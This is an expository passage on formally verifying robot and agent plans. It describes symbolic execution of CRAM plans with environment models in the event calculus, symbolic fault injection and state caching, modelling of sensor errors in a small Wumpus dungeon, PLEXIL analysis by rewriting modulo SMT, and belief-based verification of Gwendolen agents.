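*P*₂ could fail only if room 1 were clean at timepoint 2. But the percept shows that the room was dirty at timepoint 1, and detecting doesn't remove dirt, so by inertia the room is still dirty at timepoint 2 and the query is unsatisfiable. The robot doesn't clean on the other path, so it can't violate *P*₂ there.

Both paths then split again at the second `if`, because the state of room 1 reveals nothing about room 2. This gives four paths:

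| Room 1 at the start | Room 2 at the start | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| dirty | dirty | 6 |
| dirty | clean | 5 |
| clean | dirty | 5 |
| clean | clean | 4 |

The property *P*₁ is about the end of the run, so checking it only makes sense once the plan has finished. A room may be dirty halfway through. Both rooms are clean at the end of each of the four paths, so the plan is safe.

If the programmer leaves out the second Detect and reuses the old value of `dirty` for room 2, the plan acts on a stored belief about the wrong room. On the path where room 1 was dirty, the robot also cleans room 2, although the path condition doesn't require room 2 to be dirty. The safety query is therefore satisfiable, and the counterexample is a world in which only room 1 is dirty. On the path where room 1 was clean, the robot can leave room 2 dirty.

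### Conditions that no longer split paths

The eight initial configurations produce only four paths because the engine never splits on the robot's starting room. GoLeft moves the robot if it is in room 2 and has no effect in room 1. A mock in Lisp would test for this with an `if`, and since the starting room is unknown, the engine would follow both branches, for a total of eight paths. In the DEC, the condition is part of a formula, so the solver considers both cases in the same query.

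The if-then-else expressions described for SEECER's mock would have a similar effect, but the modeller would have to use them wherever the environment code might branch. A DEC description contains no jumps, so only the plan's own branches can split a path. Both approaches have the drawback that each query includes the environment's whole history up to that point, so there are fewer paths but each takes more work to check.

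The other advantage Meywerk claims is that the same description can be reused, and the Bremen experiments support this to a degree. They used one description of a shelf and a table for two plans and four faulty variants of them. In the later work on kitchens, Meywerk and colleagues used one model for three plans, changing only the types of items in the kitchen. That model had 16 fluents, 10 events and 59 logical sentences, on top of the DEC axioms. But all of these plans pick objects up and put them down elsewhere, and no one has reported using such a model for a very different task.

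### The Shopping and Shelf Filling experiments

*Verifying Safety Properties of Robotic Plans operating in Real-World Environments*, which the Bremen group presented at a symposium in October 2020, tested the method on a two-armed household robot. According to Meywerk, the robot works in a small supermarket with one shelf and one table.

In the Shopping plan, a demonstration plan from the official CRAM repository, the robot brings a given set of objects from the shelf to the table. Parts of the shelf block its view from close up, so it first moves further back and looks for all the objects. For each object, it then moves to the middle of the shelf. If the object is too far to one side, the robot steps left or right before reaching for it. It chooses a new free spot on the table each time to avoid putting one object on top of another.

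The Shelf Filling plan does the reverse. Objects can be anywhere, and each belongs in a certain row of the shelf. The plan records what it has placed. If other objects occupy the places an object could go, the plan skips that object and tries again at the end. Meywerk deliberately gave this plan more branches than the Shopping plan.

The environment description has 56 logical sentences. It divides the shelf into three rows (top, middle and bottom) with four sections each (far left, left, right and far right), so an object on the shelf can be in one of twelve places. The table is also divided into sections. The robot can be in one of three positions in front of the shelf, one further back or one at the table. Other fluents record what the robot is holding and which objects it has detected.

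This division into sections is much coarser than the coordinates the plan uses. The Shopping plan compares an object's sideways coordinate with 0.8 and −0.8 to decide whether the robot has to step aside. For the proof to apply to a real shelf, all points in a section must be on the same side of each limit, and the robot must be able to reach all of them from the same position.

Meywerk checked these properties for both plans:

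- The robot never reaches an internal error state.
- Every action has its intended effect.
- No two objects are ever in the same place.

The requirement that actions have their intended effects makes up for the missing preconditions. If the robot tries to grasp an object that is out of reach, or tries to grasp one when its gripper is already full, the action has no effect in the DEC. Without this requirement, the verifier wouldn't detect the failure until later, if at all. Two objects in the same place mean a collision in the real world.

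Each plan also had to reach its goal. All objects had to be on the table when the Shopping plan ended, and in their assigned rows when the Shelf Filling plan ended. This requirement was stricter than in the Wumpus experiments, where a plan could pass without finding the gold.

The Shopping plans had two objects and the Shelf Filling plans three. Their initial places were symbolic, and so were the robot's position, the position of its arms and the height of its torso. Meywerk also planted two faults in each plan, one at a time:

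- In Shopping, a `>=` becomes `<=`, so the robot stands in the wrong place for some objects.
- In Shopping, the robot looks for the objects from wherever it starts, without first going to the position with the overview.
- In Shelf Filling, the plan forgets an object that it meant to leave for later.
- In Shelf Filling, the plan ignores some of the occupied places on the shelf.

The wrong comparison shows why a few test runs might not be enough. With it, an object at the far left fails the test that should send the robot left, so the robot stays in the middle and can't reach the object. If the object is at the far right, the robot first goes left by mistake, but the next test in the plan sends it right before it grasps. A tester who happened to put both objects at the far right would see the robot take a detour but still reach them.

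DEC-SEECER proved the two original plans safe and found a violation in each of the four faulty ones:

| Plan | Result | Paths | Total time | Share spent generating formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | safe | 16 | 2,144 s | 92% |
| Shopping, wrong comparison | unsafe | 2 | 343 s | 87% |
| Shopping, no overview | unsafe | 1 | 176 s | 86% |
| Shelf Filling | safe | 123 | 31,370 s | 98% |
| Shelf Filling, forgotten object | unsafe | 10 | 2,823 s | 98% |
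| Shelf Filling, occupied places ignored | unsafe | 11 | 3,326 s | 98% |

As in the dungeon, finding faults took far less time than completing proofs. All six verdicts matched what Meywerk expected. The test favored the method, though, because the person who planted the faults knew what the environment model could represent. A model with twelve places on a shelf would not have revealed a fault that depends on the exact angle of a gripper.

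The Shopping plan has only 16 paths, but they cover many more situations. If both objects start on the shelf, there are up to 144 ways to place them, before counting the robot's possible starting poses. The plan's behaviour may depend only on which of the four sideways sections each object is in, which would give 4 × 4 = 16 paths. The row would then not affect the path, although it affects the arm. This is a guess, because Meywerk doesn't break the number down.

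### The cost of generating the formulas

The Shelf Filling proof took 8 hours and 43 minutes, or more than four minutes per path. The slowest Wumpus proof to finish took about four seconds per path. According to Meywerk's figures, the DEC reasoner spent all but 11 minutes of the Shelf Filling run turning the description into Boolean formulas. The solver and the symbolic execution of the plan together took the other 11 minutes, so hard logical problems don't explain the difference.

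When Mueller timed the reasoner on eight problems about a zoo in 2004, writing the formula already took about 95 to 97 percent of the total time on each. The largest formula had 4,443 variables and 28,993 clauses. The program took 44 seconds to generate it, and the solver took less than two seconds to solve it.

DEC-SEECER makes this worse because it repeatedly needs a new formula. Each action adds only one event to the description, but the reasoner can't extend a formula it has already generated. If a path has 20 actions and the tool checks safety after each one, it has to translate histories of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 steps, for a total of 210 steps. If it could reuse its earlier translations, it would only have to translate 20 steps.

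Meywerk proposes a new reasoner that extends formulas step by step and uses faster grounding methods that other researchers have developed since 2004. Some of these methods come from answer set programming, a form of logic programming that also grounds its rules before solving them. The page *Event calculus answer set programming* on the DEC reasoner's website refers to a 2012 translation of the event calculus into this form. If generating formulas took no time, the Shelf Filling proof would finish in 11 minutes and the Shopping proof in three.

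A faster generator wouldn't reduce the number of paths, however. The Shelf Filling plan involves one more object and more branches than the Shopping plan, and has 123 paths instead of 16. As in the Wumpus World, the number of paths will keep growing with every object the plan reacts to separately.

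## Actions that fail and sensors that err

The models so far assume that actions and sensors work perfectly, but real grippers slip and real sensors miss things.

In CRAM, a low-level module that can't complete its task throws a failure, which works like an exception in ordinary programming. The plan can catch the failure with a handler, which is code that tries to repair the situation. If no handler catches it, the plan usually crashes and the robot stops.

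In 2022, Meywerk and colleagues extended SEECER with symbolic fault injection, a method for finding the failures that a plan doesn't catch. Engineers have long tested circuits and software by causing faults on purpose, but symbolic versions of this technique existed mostly for embedded systems. Meywerk and colleagues knew of no earlier use on robot plans.

### One symbol per action

The method assumes that any atomic action can fail at any time, with any of its failure types. An atomic action is one that SEECER doesn't break into smaller steps, such as closing the gripper. The user chooses which actions are atomic, and treating higher-level actions as atomic makes the analysis faster but coarser.

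Grasping, for example, has two failure types. The robot throws `gripper-goal-not-reached` if its motion planner finds no way to reach the object, usually because the object is too far away. It throws `gripper-closed-completely` if the fingers close all the way, which means there is nothing between them. In simplified notation, the mock for grasping is:

```
n = new symbolic integer
if n = 1: throw gripper-goal-not-reached
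if n = 2: throw gripper-closed-completely
```

For all other values of *n*, the grasp succeeds. Nothing restricts *n*, so the state splits into three states, one for each of the two failure types and one for success. The next grasp gets a new symbol, so it can fail even if this one succeeded.

CRAM also has reasoning routines that fill in details the plan leaves open, such as where the robot should stand. Their results depend on the belief state, the surroundings and knowledge bases, none of which this model contains. The mock for such a routine therefore returns a new symbol of the right type. The modeller can restrict this symbol with an assumption, for example to a range of numbers.

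The model only lists the ways each action can fail. This saves the work of describing an environment, such as a dungeon or shelf, and the same mocks work for every plan that uses the same actions.

### Handlers on a stack

A handler in CPL encloses the code it protects, and a plan can put one handler inside another. SEECER executes a flat list of instructions, so a rewriting step first turns each handler into a function and marks where the protected code begins and ends. Here is a condensed version of Meywerk and colleagues' example:

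```
handler1(failure):
    if failure is of type gripper-goal-not-reached:
        print "Grasping failed"
    else:
        throw failure again

start-failure-handling handler1
grasp the object
end-failure-handling
```

SEECER keeps the active handler functions on a stack. `start-failure-handling` puts a function on top, and `end-failure-handling` removes it. When an action throws a failure, SEECER runs the function on top. If that function finishes normally, the failure counts as handled, and the plan continues after the point where the failure occurred. If the function throws the same failure or a new one, SEECER runs the next function on the stack. If no function is left, the failure is a top-level failure, which would crash the plan in a real run.

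In the example, the grasp has three outcomes. If *n* is 1, the handler prints the warning and the plan continues. If *n* is 2, the handler rethrows the failure, and SEECER reports `gripper-closed-completely` as a top-level failure because no other handler is left. Otherwise the grasp succeeds.

That bug is easy to see in a dozen lines of code but harder to see when a handler's own repair fails. In an invented example, an inner handler responds to `gripper-goal-not-reached` by driving closer and trying again, while an outer handler catches only `object-unreachable`. If something blocks the way, driving throws `path-blocked` from inside the inner handler. The outer handler has no case for this type, so it throws it again and the plan crashes.

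A tester sees this crash only if the grasp fails and the drive then fails too. If the grasp fails once in 20 runs and the drive once in 50, independently, the crash occurs about once in 1,000 runs. SEECER can find the crash however rarely these failures occur, because it treats the path on which both actions fail like any other feasible path.

### Unhandled failures in all eight plans

Meywerk and colleagues tested the method on a set of CRAM plans for fetching and delivering objects. The set has 17 atomic actions and seven reasoning routines. Each action can fail in one to three ways, and there are 13 failure types in total. Four low-level plans, such as the one for picking something up, combine atomic actions, and eight high-level plans combine atomic actions with low-level plans. The plans for searching and fetching nest up to five failure handlers.

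SEECER found unhandled failures in all eight high-level plans when it was run on each one separately, with symbols for all of the plan's arguments. In some cases the programmers had not written a handler. Other failures reached the top level only when an action inside a handler also failed, or after several handlers had failed to resolve them.

Checking each plan separately may overcount unhandled failures. These plans often respond to a failure they can't repair by throwing a new one for a higher-level plan to catch. If the fetching plan does this on purpose, the failure looks unhandled when that plan runs alone, even if the plan that calls it has a suitable handler. The Transporting plan calls several of the other high-level plans, so its result is the most informative, and it had unhandled failures too.

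### State caching

Letting every action fail produces many paths. A plan that performs eight actions in a row, each with two failure types, and handles every failure has 3⁸ = 6,561 paths. But many handlers don't change what the plan does afterward. In the grasping example, the plan does exactly the same thing after the printed warning as after a successful grasp, so exploring both paths to the end is redundant.

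State caching avoids this. The user chooses checkpoints in the plan, and SEECER stores every state that reaches one. If a later state is identical to a stored one, SEECER drops it, because the earlier path already covers or will cover everything that can happen from there. With a checkpoint after each of the eight actions, only 17 paths remain. One runs to the end, and for each action, two others stop at the checkpoint that follows it.

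Identical states are common here because, unlike in the dungeon, there is no environment to remember.

They are identical only if we ignore some details, though. The path condition after the warning contains *n* = 1, and after a successful grasp it contains *n* ≠ 1 and *n* ≠ 2. The plan never uses *n* again, so the user tells SEECER to ignore it.

Meywerk and colleagues ran all eight plans with and without caching, with a limit of one hour:

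| Plan | Paths with caching | Time | Paths without caching | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating | 7 | 11 s | 7 | 11 s |
| Turning | 17 | 12 s | 24 | 12 s |
| Searching | 55 | 12 s | 877 | 12 s |
| Delivering | 373 | 14 s | 47,185 | 126 s |
| Accessing | 1,841 | 18 s | 7,121 | 22 s |
| Sealing | 1,841 | 18 s | 7,121 | 22 s |
| Fetching | 4,105 | 37 s | unknown | over 1 h |
| Transporting | 59,161 | 568 s | unknown | over 1 h |

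Most of the 11 seconds for the Navigating plan went into setup and compilation. Caching makes little difference to the small plans, but it reduces the number of paths for the Delivering plan by a factor of 126. The two largest plans don't finish without it.

The Transporting plan also takes only about a hundredth of a second per path, far less than the dungeon plans. This is probably because most queries here only require the solver to check whether a new integer can equal 1, 2 or 3, which is trivial.

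### What a wrong choice can hide

The user picks the values to ignore by hand, and a bad choice can hide a bug. Suppose a handler sets the variable `has-cup` to false after a failed grasp, and the plan later performs an action that has no failure handler if `has-cup` is false. If the user has set SEECER to ignore `has-cup`, it treats the state after the failed grasp as identical to the state after a successful one. SEECER therefore drops the failed state at the checkpoint, never reaches the unprotected action, and may report that the plan handles every failure. Meywerk plans to determine these values automatically from the plan's control flow, which would remove this source of error.

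SEECER compares states by their hashes, short numbers computed from each state's contents. Two different states can have the same hash by chance, so a match needs to be confirmed by comparing the full states. Otherwise, SEECER could mistake one state for the other and miss a path.

Caching can also let SEECER finish checking a plan that repeats a grasp until it works. Every attempt can fail, so the tree of paths is infinite. With a checkpoint before the grasp, the state after a failed attempt matches the state before it, so SEECER drops the path. This is correct for unhandled failures, but the robot may keep trying forever. A cap on the number of actions would reveal this, but only if SEECER does not ignore the counter.

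### Handled does not mean safe

If SEECER finds no top-level failure, it has proved that no failure goes unhandled, which is much weaker than proving physical safety. A programmer could satisfy the check by giving every action a handler that prints a warning. After failing to grasp a cup, the robot would then carry on to the table with an empty gripper and perform the motions of putting the cup down. If it failed to close a drawer, it might drive into it. The model can't represent either problem because it contains no cup or drawer.

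The results can also be too pessimistic. Each symbol is free, so a reasoning routine's result doesn't depend on what happened before. One routine may select the left arm for picking up a cup, and a later one may return that the cup is in the right hand. SEECER still follows this inconsistent path and reports any unhandled failure it ends in. An action can also fail in the model in circumstances where it never would in reality. Meywerk and colleagues don't report how many of the failures they found could occur on a real robot.

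Such false alarms are tolerable when checking failure handling, because the usual fix is to add another handler, which does little harm if the robot never needs it. They would make the method useless for checking a safety condition, because nearly every plan can cause an accident if no rules constrain how the world behaves.

### Steps that fail unnoticed

The worst-case assumption covers only failures that the robot notices and reports. To cover the others, the model needs a world again, with extra symbols for the errors. The two by two dungeon is small enough to try this by hand. (The derivations from here to the end of the discussion of misreadings don't come from the Bremen papers.)

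As before, there is one pit, in a room (*x*, *y*) other than the entrance, and *A* stands for these assumptions. The agent perceives at the entrance, walks north, perceives again and walks east, but it goes back and climbs out as soon as it perceives a breeze.

To model steps that fail without warning, the mock creates a new symbolic Boolean for each step and leaves the agent where it is if the Boolean is true. If the step north fails, the agent is still at the entrance but acts as if it were in (0,1). It again perceives no breeze and walks east into (1,0). The agent survives because this room is next to the entrance, so a pit there would have caused a breeze at the entrance.

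The plan therefore stays safe no matter how many steps fail, but it doesn't always get the agent out. If the step back south fails, the agent tries to climb out from (0,1), where there is no exit.

### Missed breezes

Sensors are less forgiving. Let *B*₁ be the formula for a breeze at the entrance and *B*₂ the formula for a breeze in (0,1). To let the sensor miss a breeze, the mock creates a new Boolean *m* for each perceiving action and returns

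*B* ∧ ¬*m*

instead of *B*. Steps work perfectly again.

The agent now walks north if there is no breeze or if the sensor has missed it. The query at the first safety assertion becomes

*A* ∧ (¬*B*₁ ∨ *m*₁) ∧ *x* = 0 ∧ *y* = 1

This query was unsatisfiable with a perfect sensor. When the sensor can err, *m*₁ = true and a pit directly north of the entrance satisfy it. The counterexample consists of a dungeon layout and a misreading, and a programmer needs both to reproduce the accident.

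If the engine carries on to look for more violations, it finds another at the step east:

*A* ∧ (¬*B*₁ ∨ *m*₁) ∧ (¬*B*₂ ∨ *m*₂) ∧ *x* = 1 ∧ *y* = 1

A pit in (1,1) causes no breeze at the entrance, so the value of *m*₁ doesn't matter, but *m*₂ has to be true. A single missed breeze has the following effect in each dungeon:

| Pit | Missed breeze | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | at the entrance | the agent falls in on the step north |
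| (1,1) | in (0,1) | the agent falls in on the step east |
| (1,0) | at the entrance | the agent walks north and east, and survives |

The last row shows why testing with a faulty sensor can mislead. The sensor misses a pit right next to the agent, and nothing bad happens.

### False alarms

Now suppose the sensor never misses a breeze but sometimes reports one that isn't there. The mock returns *B* ∨ *f*, with a new Boolean *f* for each perceiving action. The agent walks north only if this is false, so the query is

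*A* ∧ ¬*B*₁ ∧ ¬*f*₁ ∧ *x* = 0 ∧ *y* = 1

This query adds a condition to the old one, which was already unsatisfiable, so it is unsatisfiable too. The same is true of the step east. After a false alarm in (0,1), the agent walks back to the entrance, where there is never a pit. The plan is therefore safe no matter how many false alarms occur, but the agent may leave the dungeon unnecessarily.

The proof works because this plan sends the agent into new rooms only when the agent perceives nothing. Other plans rely on conclusions drawn from a breeze, so a false alarm can kill the agent. For example, suppose an agent in a three by three grid with one pit perceives no breeze at the entrance and then visits both neighbouring rooms, (0,1) and (1,0). If it perceives a breeze in both, it concludes that the pit must be in (1,1), the only room other than the entrance that is next to both, and that (2,0)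 is therefore safe. The plan then sends the agent to (2,0).

With a perfect sensor, the conclusion is correct. But if the pit is in (2,0), the breeze in (1,0) is real, and one false alarm in (0,1) is enough to send the agent into the pit. Whether false alarms are harmless therefore depends on the plan, and the solver can check whether they are for a given plan.

### Limiting the number of misreadings

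If the sensor can make both kinds of error without limit, the mock returns

(*B* ∧ ¬*m*) ∨ (¬*B* ∧ *f*)

This formula can be true or false for any value of *B*, depending on *m* and *f*. The percept therefore acts as a free symbol and carries no information about the pit, so any plan that might enter a room other than the entrance fails the check.

The modeller has to restrict the errors to get a useful answer. One way is to assume that at most *k* readings in a run are wrong. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, for missed breezes this is

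*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … ≤ *k*

The original proof holds for *k* = 0, but both fatal cases are possible with *k* = 1, so even one missed breeze makes the plan unsafe.

A more careful plan can. Suppose the agent perceives twice in each room and continues only if both readings show no breeze. It then walks north if

¬*B*₁ ∨ (*m*₁ ∧ *m*₁′)

where *m*₁ and *m*₁′ belong to the two readings at the entrance. If at most one reading in the run is wrong, *m*₁ and *m*₁′ can't both be true. This leaves ¬*B*₁, and the proof for the perfect sensor applies again. In general, *k* + 1 readings per room protect this plan against *k* missed breezes. A plan that needs the correct answer despite errors of both kinds can take 2*k* + 1 readings and go with the majority.

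The bound is an assumption, and if it is too strong, no counterexample will reveal this. A limit of one error per run is plausible for a plan with four readings but not for one with four hundred. The bound also suits only independent errors. It excludes the case where dust covers the sensor and makes every reading wrong. The modeller can represent this case with a single Boolean, *blocked*, for the whole run, so that each percept is *B* ∧ ¬*blocked*. Perceiving twice then doesn't help, and the solver again finds the pit north of the entrance. None of this accounts for how probable an error is.

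Limiting the size of the error is more natural for sensors that measure a quantity. If a camera locates objects to within five centimetres, the mock can return the true coordinate plus a symbolic real number between −0.05 and 0.05. The reading for an object at 0.78 could then fall on either side of the Shopping plan's limit of 0.8, so the robot would have to be able to reach the object from both positions.

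### Symbolic readings in NASA's plan language

Researchers working with NASA developed a similar treatment of sensor readings for PLEXIL (Plan Execution Interchange Language), which NASA designed for autonomous spacecraft operations. PLEXIL has run on robotic rovers and a prototype Mars drill, according to *Symbolic Reachability Analysis for Rewrite Theories* (Rocha Niño, 2012).

A PLEXIL plan is a tree of nodes. Each node has conditions that determine things such as when it starts, and a condition can look up an external variable such as a temperature. When a value changes, all affected nodes react at the same time. The plan then processes all the consequences before it takes in the next external change.

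*Rewriting modulo SMT and open system analysis* (Rocha, Meseguer and Muñoz, 2017) describes a method that analyses such plans without fixing the readings. A state is a pair (*t*; *φ*), where *t* describes the plan and its surroundings, with symbols for the unknown values, and *φ* is a constraint on those symbols that serves as the path condition. A rewrite rule replaces one pair with the next and adds its own condition to the constraint. An SMT solver checks whether the new constraint is satisfiable, and the method discards the step if it is not.

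A rule may also introduce symbols that don't occur in the old state to represent the environment's choices. In one of their examples, a thermostat switches an air conditioner on when the temperature is above a set value. At each clock tick, the temperature becomes a new symbol. A condition on the rule can exclude readings the environment would never produce. The published clock rule has no such condition, so the temperature can jump from 20 degrees to 5,000 in one tick. A modeller could add a condition that the temperature changes by at most two degrees per tick, which is the same kind of restriction as the bound on the camera's error.

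They demonstrate the method on a small plan with an external integer *S*:

```
x = 0
invariant: x >= 0
NonNeg:  start when S >= 0,  x := 1
NonPos:  start when S <= 0,  x := 2
```

If *S* is 0, both nodes start at the same time and try to write different values to `x`. This is a race condition. PLEXIL has optional priorities for resolving it, but this plan doesn't use them. A tester who picks *S* at random from all 32-bit integers would hit 0 about once in four billion attempts.

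With no restriction on *S*, the tool showed that the plan can have a race. Assuming *S* ≥ 1, it proved that there is no race and that `x` never becomes negative. Each of the three checks took about half a second of processor time. The plan is tiny, so these results demonstrate the method but give little evidence about larger plans.

Both nodes have to read the same symbol, as with repeated percepts in the dungeon. Otherwise the tool would still report a race after the programmer fixed the plan by changing the second condition to *S* < 0.

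A PLEXIL lookup can also fail and return the special value `unknown`. The symbol *S* in these checks stands for an integer, so the proofs cover every number the sensor might report but not a failed lookup. A failed lookup would need a separate case, much like a failure type of an atomic action.

A larger example by Rocha Niño shows that unfortunate events can also combine. A 929-line PLEXIL plan models a car with cruise control, its driver and a traffic light. Three external Booleans determine whether another car merges from a ramp, whether the driver speeds up to stay ahead of it, and whether the driver later lets the car roll to a stop instead of braking. The car must not be moving at the intersection when the light is red.

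The model checker found a violation in only one of the eight combinations, when all three Booleans are true. The driver accelerates past the merging car, then takes a foot off the pedal when the light turns yellow, but forgets that the cruise control is on. The cruise control holds the speed for a moment, and the driver then brakes too late. This analysis used concrete values for the Booleans, which is feasible with eight combinations but not with an unrestricted integer.

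Symbolic readings make the search larger. In *Guarded Terms for Rewriting Modulo SMT*, Bae and Rocha (2017) note that a PLEXIL plan has only one possible run when its readings are known, but can branch so much when they are symbolic that the analysis becomes infeasible. They propose guarded terms, which store alternatives in a single state in the form "*u*₁ if *ψ*, otherwise *u*₂". Guarded terms resemble state merging with if-then-else expressions more than state caching, since they combine states that differ.

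In one of their examples, numbers move between two channels according to conditions on their sums, and the search checks whether the system can get stuck. The ordinary symbolic search produced no result within five minutes. With guarded terms, the search finished in under a second and proved that the system can't get stuck from the given starting states. Their main case study, which also appears in *Symbolic state space reduction with guarded terms for rewriting modulo SMT* (2019), is a priority queue, so it doesn't show how much guarded terms would help with PLEXIL plans.

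## Checking what the agent believes against what is true

If the sensor misses the breeze at the entrance of the two by two dungeon and the pit is directly to the north, the agent walks north and falls in. It did nothing reckless, because as far as it could tell, the room was safe. A verifier could therefore check two different claims about a plan:

- The agent never enters a dangerous room.
- The agent never enters a room it believes to be dangerous.

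To compare what the agent believes with what is true, suppose the plan keeps a list of the rooms where the pit could be. At first the list contains (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). If the agent perceives no breeze at the entrance, the plan crosses off (1,0) and (0,1). If it perceives a breeze, the plan crosses off (1,1). The agent enters a new room only if that room is not on the list.

The second claim holds for this plan whatever the sensor returns, because the plan checks the list before every step. Proving it doesn't require knowing how pits cause breezes. The first claim fails after the sensor misses a single breeze, because the plan then crosses (0,1) off the list even though the pit is there, and the agent walks into it.

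An agent can also survive a step that it had good reason to think might kill it. In the faulty plan whose first test was inverted, the agent perceives a breeze and walks north anyway, and it survives if the pit is to the east.

### Sound beliefs

A consistency assertion can compare the agent's stored position with its real one. A list of possibilities can't equal the truth in this way, but it can include it. Let us call a belief state sound if it allows every configuration that satisfies the path condition. A configuration here includes any misreadings, and it determines everything that follows from the initial facts, such as the agent's current room. (This definition and the dungeon examples don't come from the Bremen papers.)

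If *Bel* is a formula for what the belief state allows, the belief state is sound exactly when

*pc* ∧ ¬*Bel*

is unsatisfiable. This has the same form as the query for any other assertion, so the programmer only has to assert, after each change to the list, that the pit's real room is still on it.

With a perfect sensor and no breeze at the entrance, the list contains only (1,1), and the query is

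*A* ∧ ¬*B*₁ ∧ ¬(*x* = 1 ∧ *y* = 1)

This is unsatisfiable, so the belief is sound. If the sensor can miss a breeze, the query becomes

*A* ∧ (¬*B*₁ ∨ *m*₁) ∧ ¬(*x* = 1 ∧ *y* = 1)

and a missed breeze with the pit in (0,1) or (1,0) satisfies it. The assertion fails before the agent has taken a step. It also fails for the pit in (1,0), where the agent would have survived with a false belief.

Soundness connects the two safety claims:

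1. The agent enters a room only if its belief state allows no configuration with a danger there.
2. Its belief state allows every configuration that satisfies the path condition.
3. Therefore no configuration that satisfies the path condition has a danger there.

The last line is the ordinary safety assertion. A safety proof can therefore have two parts, one about the plan's choices and one about how its beliefs relate to the world, and only the second needs an environment model.

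Soundness alone is easy to achieve. If a plan never rules out any possibility, its beliefs are sound, but the agent never moves. A belief can also be sound but less precise than the evidence permits. In the Wumpus example, the agent in (1,0) shot east and missed, which proved that the Wumpus was in (1,1). A plan that still stores "(1,1) or (2,0)" has a sound belief state, but the agent may turn back from the gold unnecessarily.

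### Path conditions and knowledge

A path condition can include distinctions that the agent has never perceived, so it may not describe what the agent knows.

If the mock tests for a pit in each direction with a separate `if`, a breeze at the entrance leaves two paths, one with the pit to the east and one with the pit to the north. The agent can't tell which path it is on.

Shooting has the same effect. When the agent perceived a stench at the entrance of the three-by-three dungeon without pits and shot north, the mock split the state into a hit and a miss. On the hit path, the path condition implies that the Wumpus is dead. But the agent hasn't perceived anything since the shot, so as far as it knows, the Wumpus may be alive in (1,0).

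To find out what the agent can know, we have to collect all paths on which it has performed the same actions and received the same percepts, and join their path conditions with "or":

*K* = *pc*₁ ∨ *pc*₂ ∨ …

The agent can know a fact only if *K* implies it. After the shot, *K* allows the Wumpus to have started in (0,1) or (1,0), so the agent can't know that (1,0) is safe.

This doesn't affect the soundness check. The plan computes its belief state from percepts and its own variables, so the belief state is the same on all of these paths. The belief state allows everything in *K* if and only if it allows everything in each path condition, so the engine can check the path conditions one at a time.

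Checking precision, by contrast, requires comparing the belief state with *K*, which involves several paths, while an assertion has access to only one. Suppose a programmer asserts that the belief state allows nothing that the path condition rules out. After the breeze, this assertion fails on both paths because the list contains both (1,0) and (0,1), even though no agent could have concluded more from a single breeze.

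The extra distinctions don't make safety assertions unreliable either. If the plan sends the agent east right after the shot, it does so on both paths, and the assertion fails on the path where the arrow missed. So if a plan passes in every configuration, then whenever the agent enters a room, its percepts up to then have ruled out a danger there, even if the plan's stored record doesn't contain that conclusion.

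### Verifying choices instead of outcomes

Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, propose proving only that the agent never chooses an option it believes will lead to a bad situation. Their proposal is for systems with separate layers, such as an unmanned aircraft in which an autopilot handles the continuous control of flight, while the agent picks the destination and steps in when something unexpected happens. The agent's decisions mostly depend on yes-or-no facts, such as whether a reading has crossed a threshold, so a program can check them all.

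They write such agents in Gwendolen, a language whose programs consist of beliefs, goals and rules. To introduce languages of this kind, they use a rule for an agent that wants to eat and believes it has money but no food. The agent goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and adds the belief that it has eaten. It adds this belief because it reached the end of the rule, without any sensor confirming the meal.

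The tool AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) then checks the program by running the agent's actual code, as SEECER does, and exploring every possible execution. The properties it checks use temporal logic, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", with extra operators for what the agent believes (B), intends (I) and does (A).

The basic version has no environment model. Whenever a percept could arrive, AJPF follows one execution in which it arrives and one in which it doesn't. Each percept is therefore as unconstrained as the free symbols that would cause false accidents in the dungeon. This suits a property such as "the agent never chooses what it believes to be dangerous", which should hold whatever the agent perceives. Fisher and colleagues concede that this branching produces a large number of states.

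One of their examples is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

In words, the property is that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The property still holds if the sensors miss a survivor buried under rubble and the robot leaves that person behind. Fisher and colleagues don't count this as an error in the system, since the robot made the best decision it could with the information it had. If we also assume that the sensors detect every survivor and that the motors work, we can derive that the robot really does find the person or the area really is empty.

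A satellite that has to stay on a certain path provides another example. Nobody can prove that it will always stay there, because a broken fuel line might push it off. Fisher and colleagues verified instead that if the satellite notices it has left the path, it will form the intention to return:

□(B ¬on_path ⇒ ◇ I on_path)

Whether it notices depends on its sensors, and the researchers leave that question to other methods. The satellite work also uncovered real bugs. The satellite could try to go to two places at once if a message with a new destination arrived while it was dealing with the fuel line.

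They give two reasons for verifying an agent's choices. One is that no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. The other is that we judge people in a similar way. We consider a pilot safe if they make the safest choice given the available information, even if an accident follows. When authorities certify an aircraft, they usually assume that the pilot means well, whereas we can prove this for a program.

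### With or without an environment model

Meywerk argues the opposite in the dissertation, that a plan's behaviour can be judged only together with a model of its environment. The plan doesn't contain the rules that make a step fatal.

Proving a property of an agent's beliefs may establish little about its safety, and the property is easier to satisfy when the agent records less. In the three-line dungeon fragment, the agent never checks for a breeze, so it never believes that any room contains a pit. It therefore passes the test "never enters a room it believes to contain a pit" in every dungeon, but it dies in some of them.

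Fisher and colleagues partly address this with properties that require the agent to hold certain beliefs before it acts. The rescue robot, for example, may leave only if it believes its work is done. In the dungeon, we could require the agent to believe a room is free of pits before it enters. The fragment would violate this property, but a careless programmer could satisfy it by adding the belief without evidence, just as the rule about eating adds the belief in a meal. Fisher and colleagues accept that the accuracy of beliefs needs separate analysis, and their article deals only with the agent's choices.

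Their objection to environment models is also serious. The modeller who thought that breezes spread diagonally obtained a proof for a plan that can kill the agent. A belief property would have been unaffected, because it does not depend on how breezes spread. A defender of environment models can reply that the mistake was at least written down, so someone could find it by inspecting the model or comparing it with a simulator. The belief approach also needs assumptions about the world to reach any conclusion about the world, and an assumption such as "the sensors detect every survivor" is itself a small environment model.

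In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated version of NASA's Mars rover a Gwendolen agent that patrols three waypoints and has to avoid high radiation. With AJPF, they proved for each waypoint that after the agent sets off for it, the agent eventually believes it has arrived. AJPF can express only properties of the agent, so they used other tools for the rest of the system.

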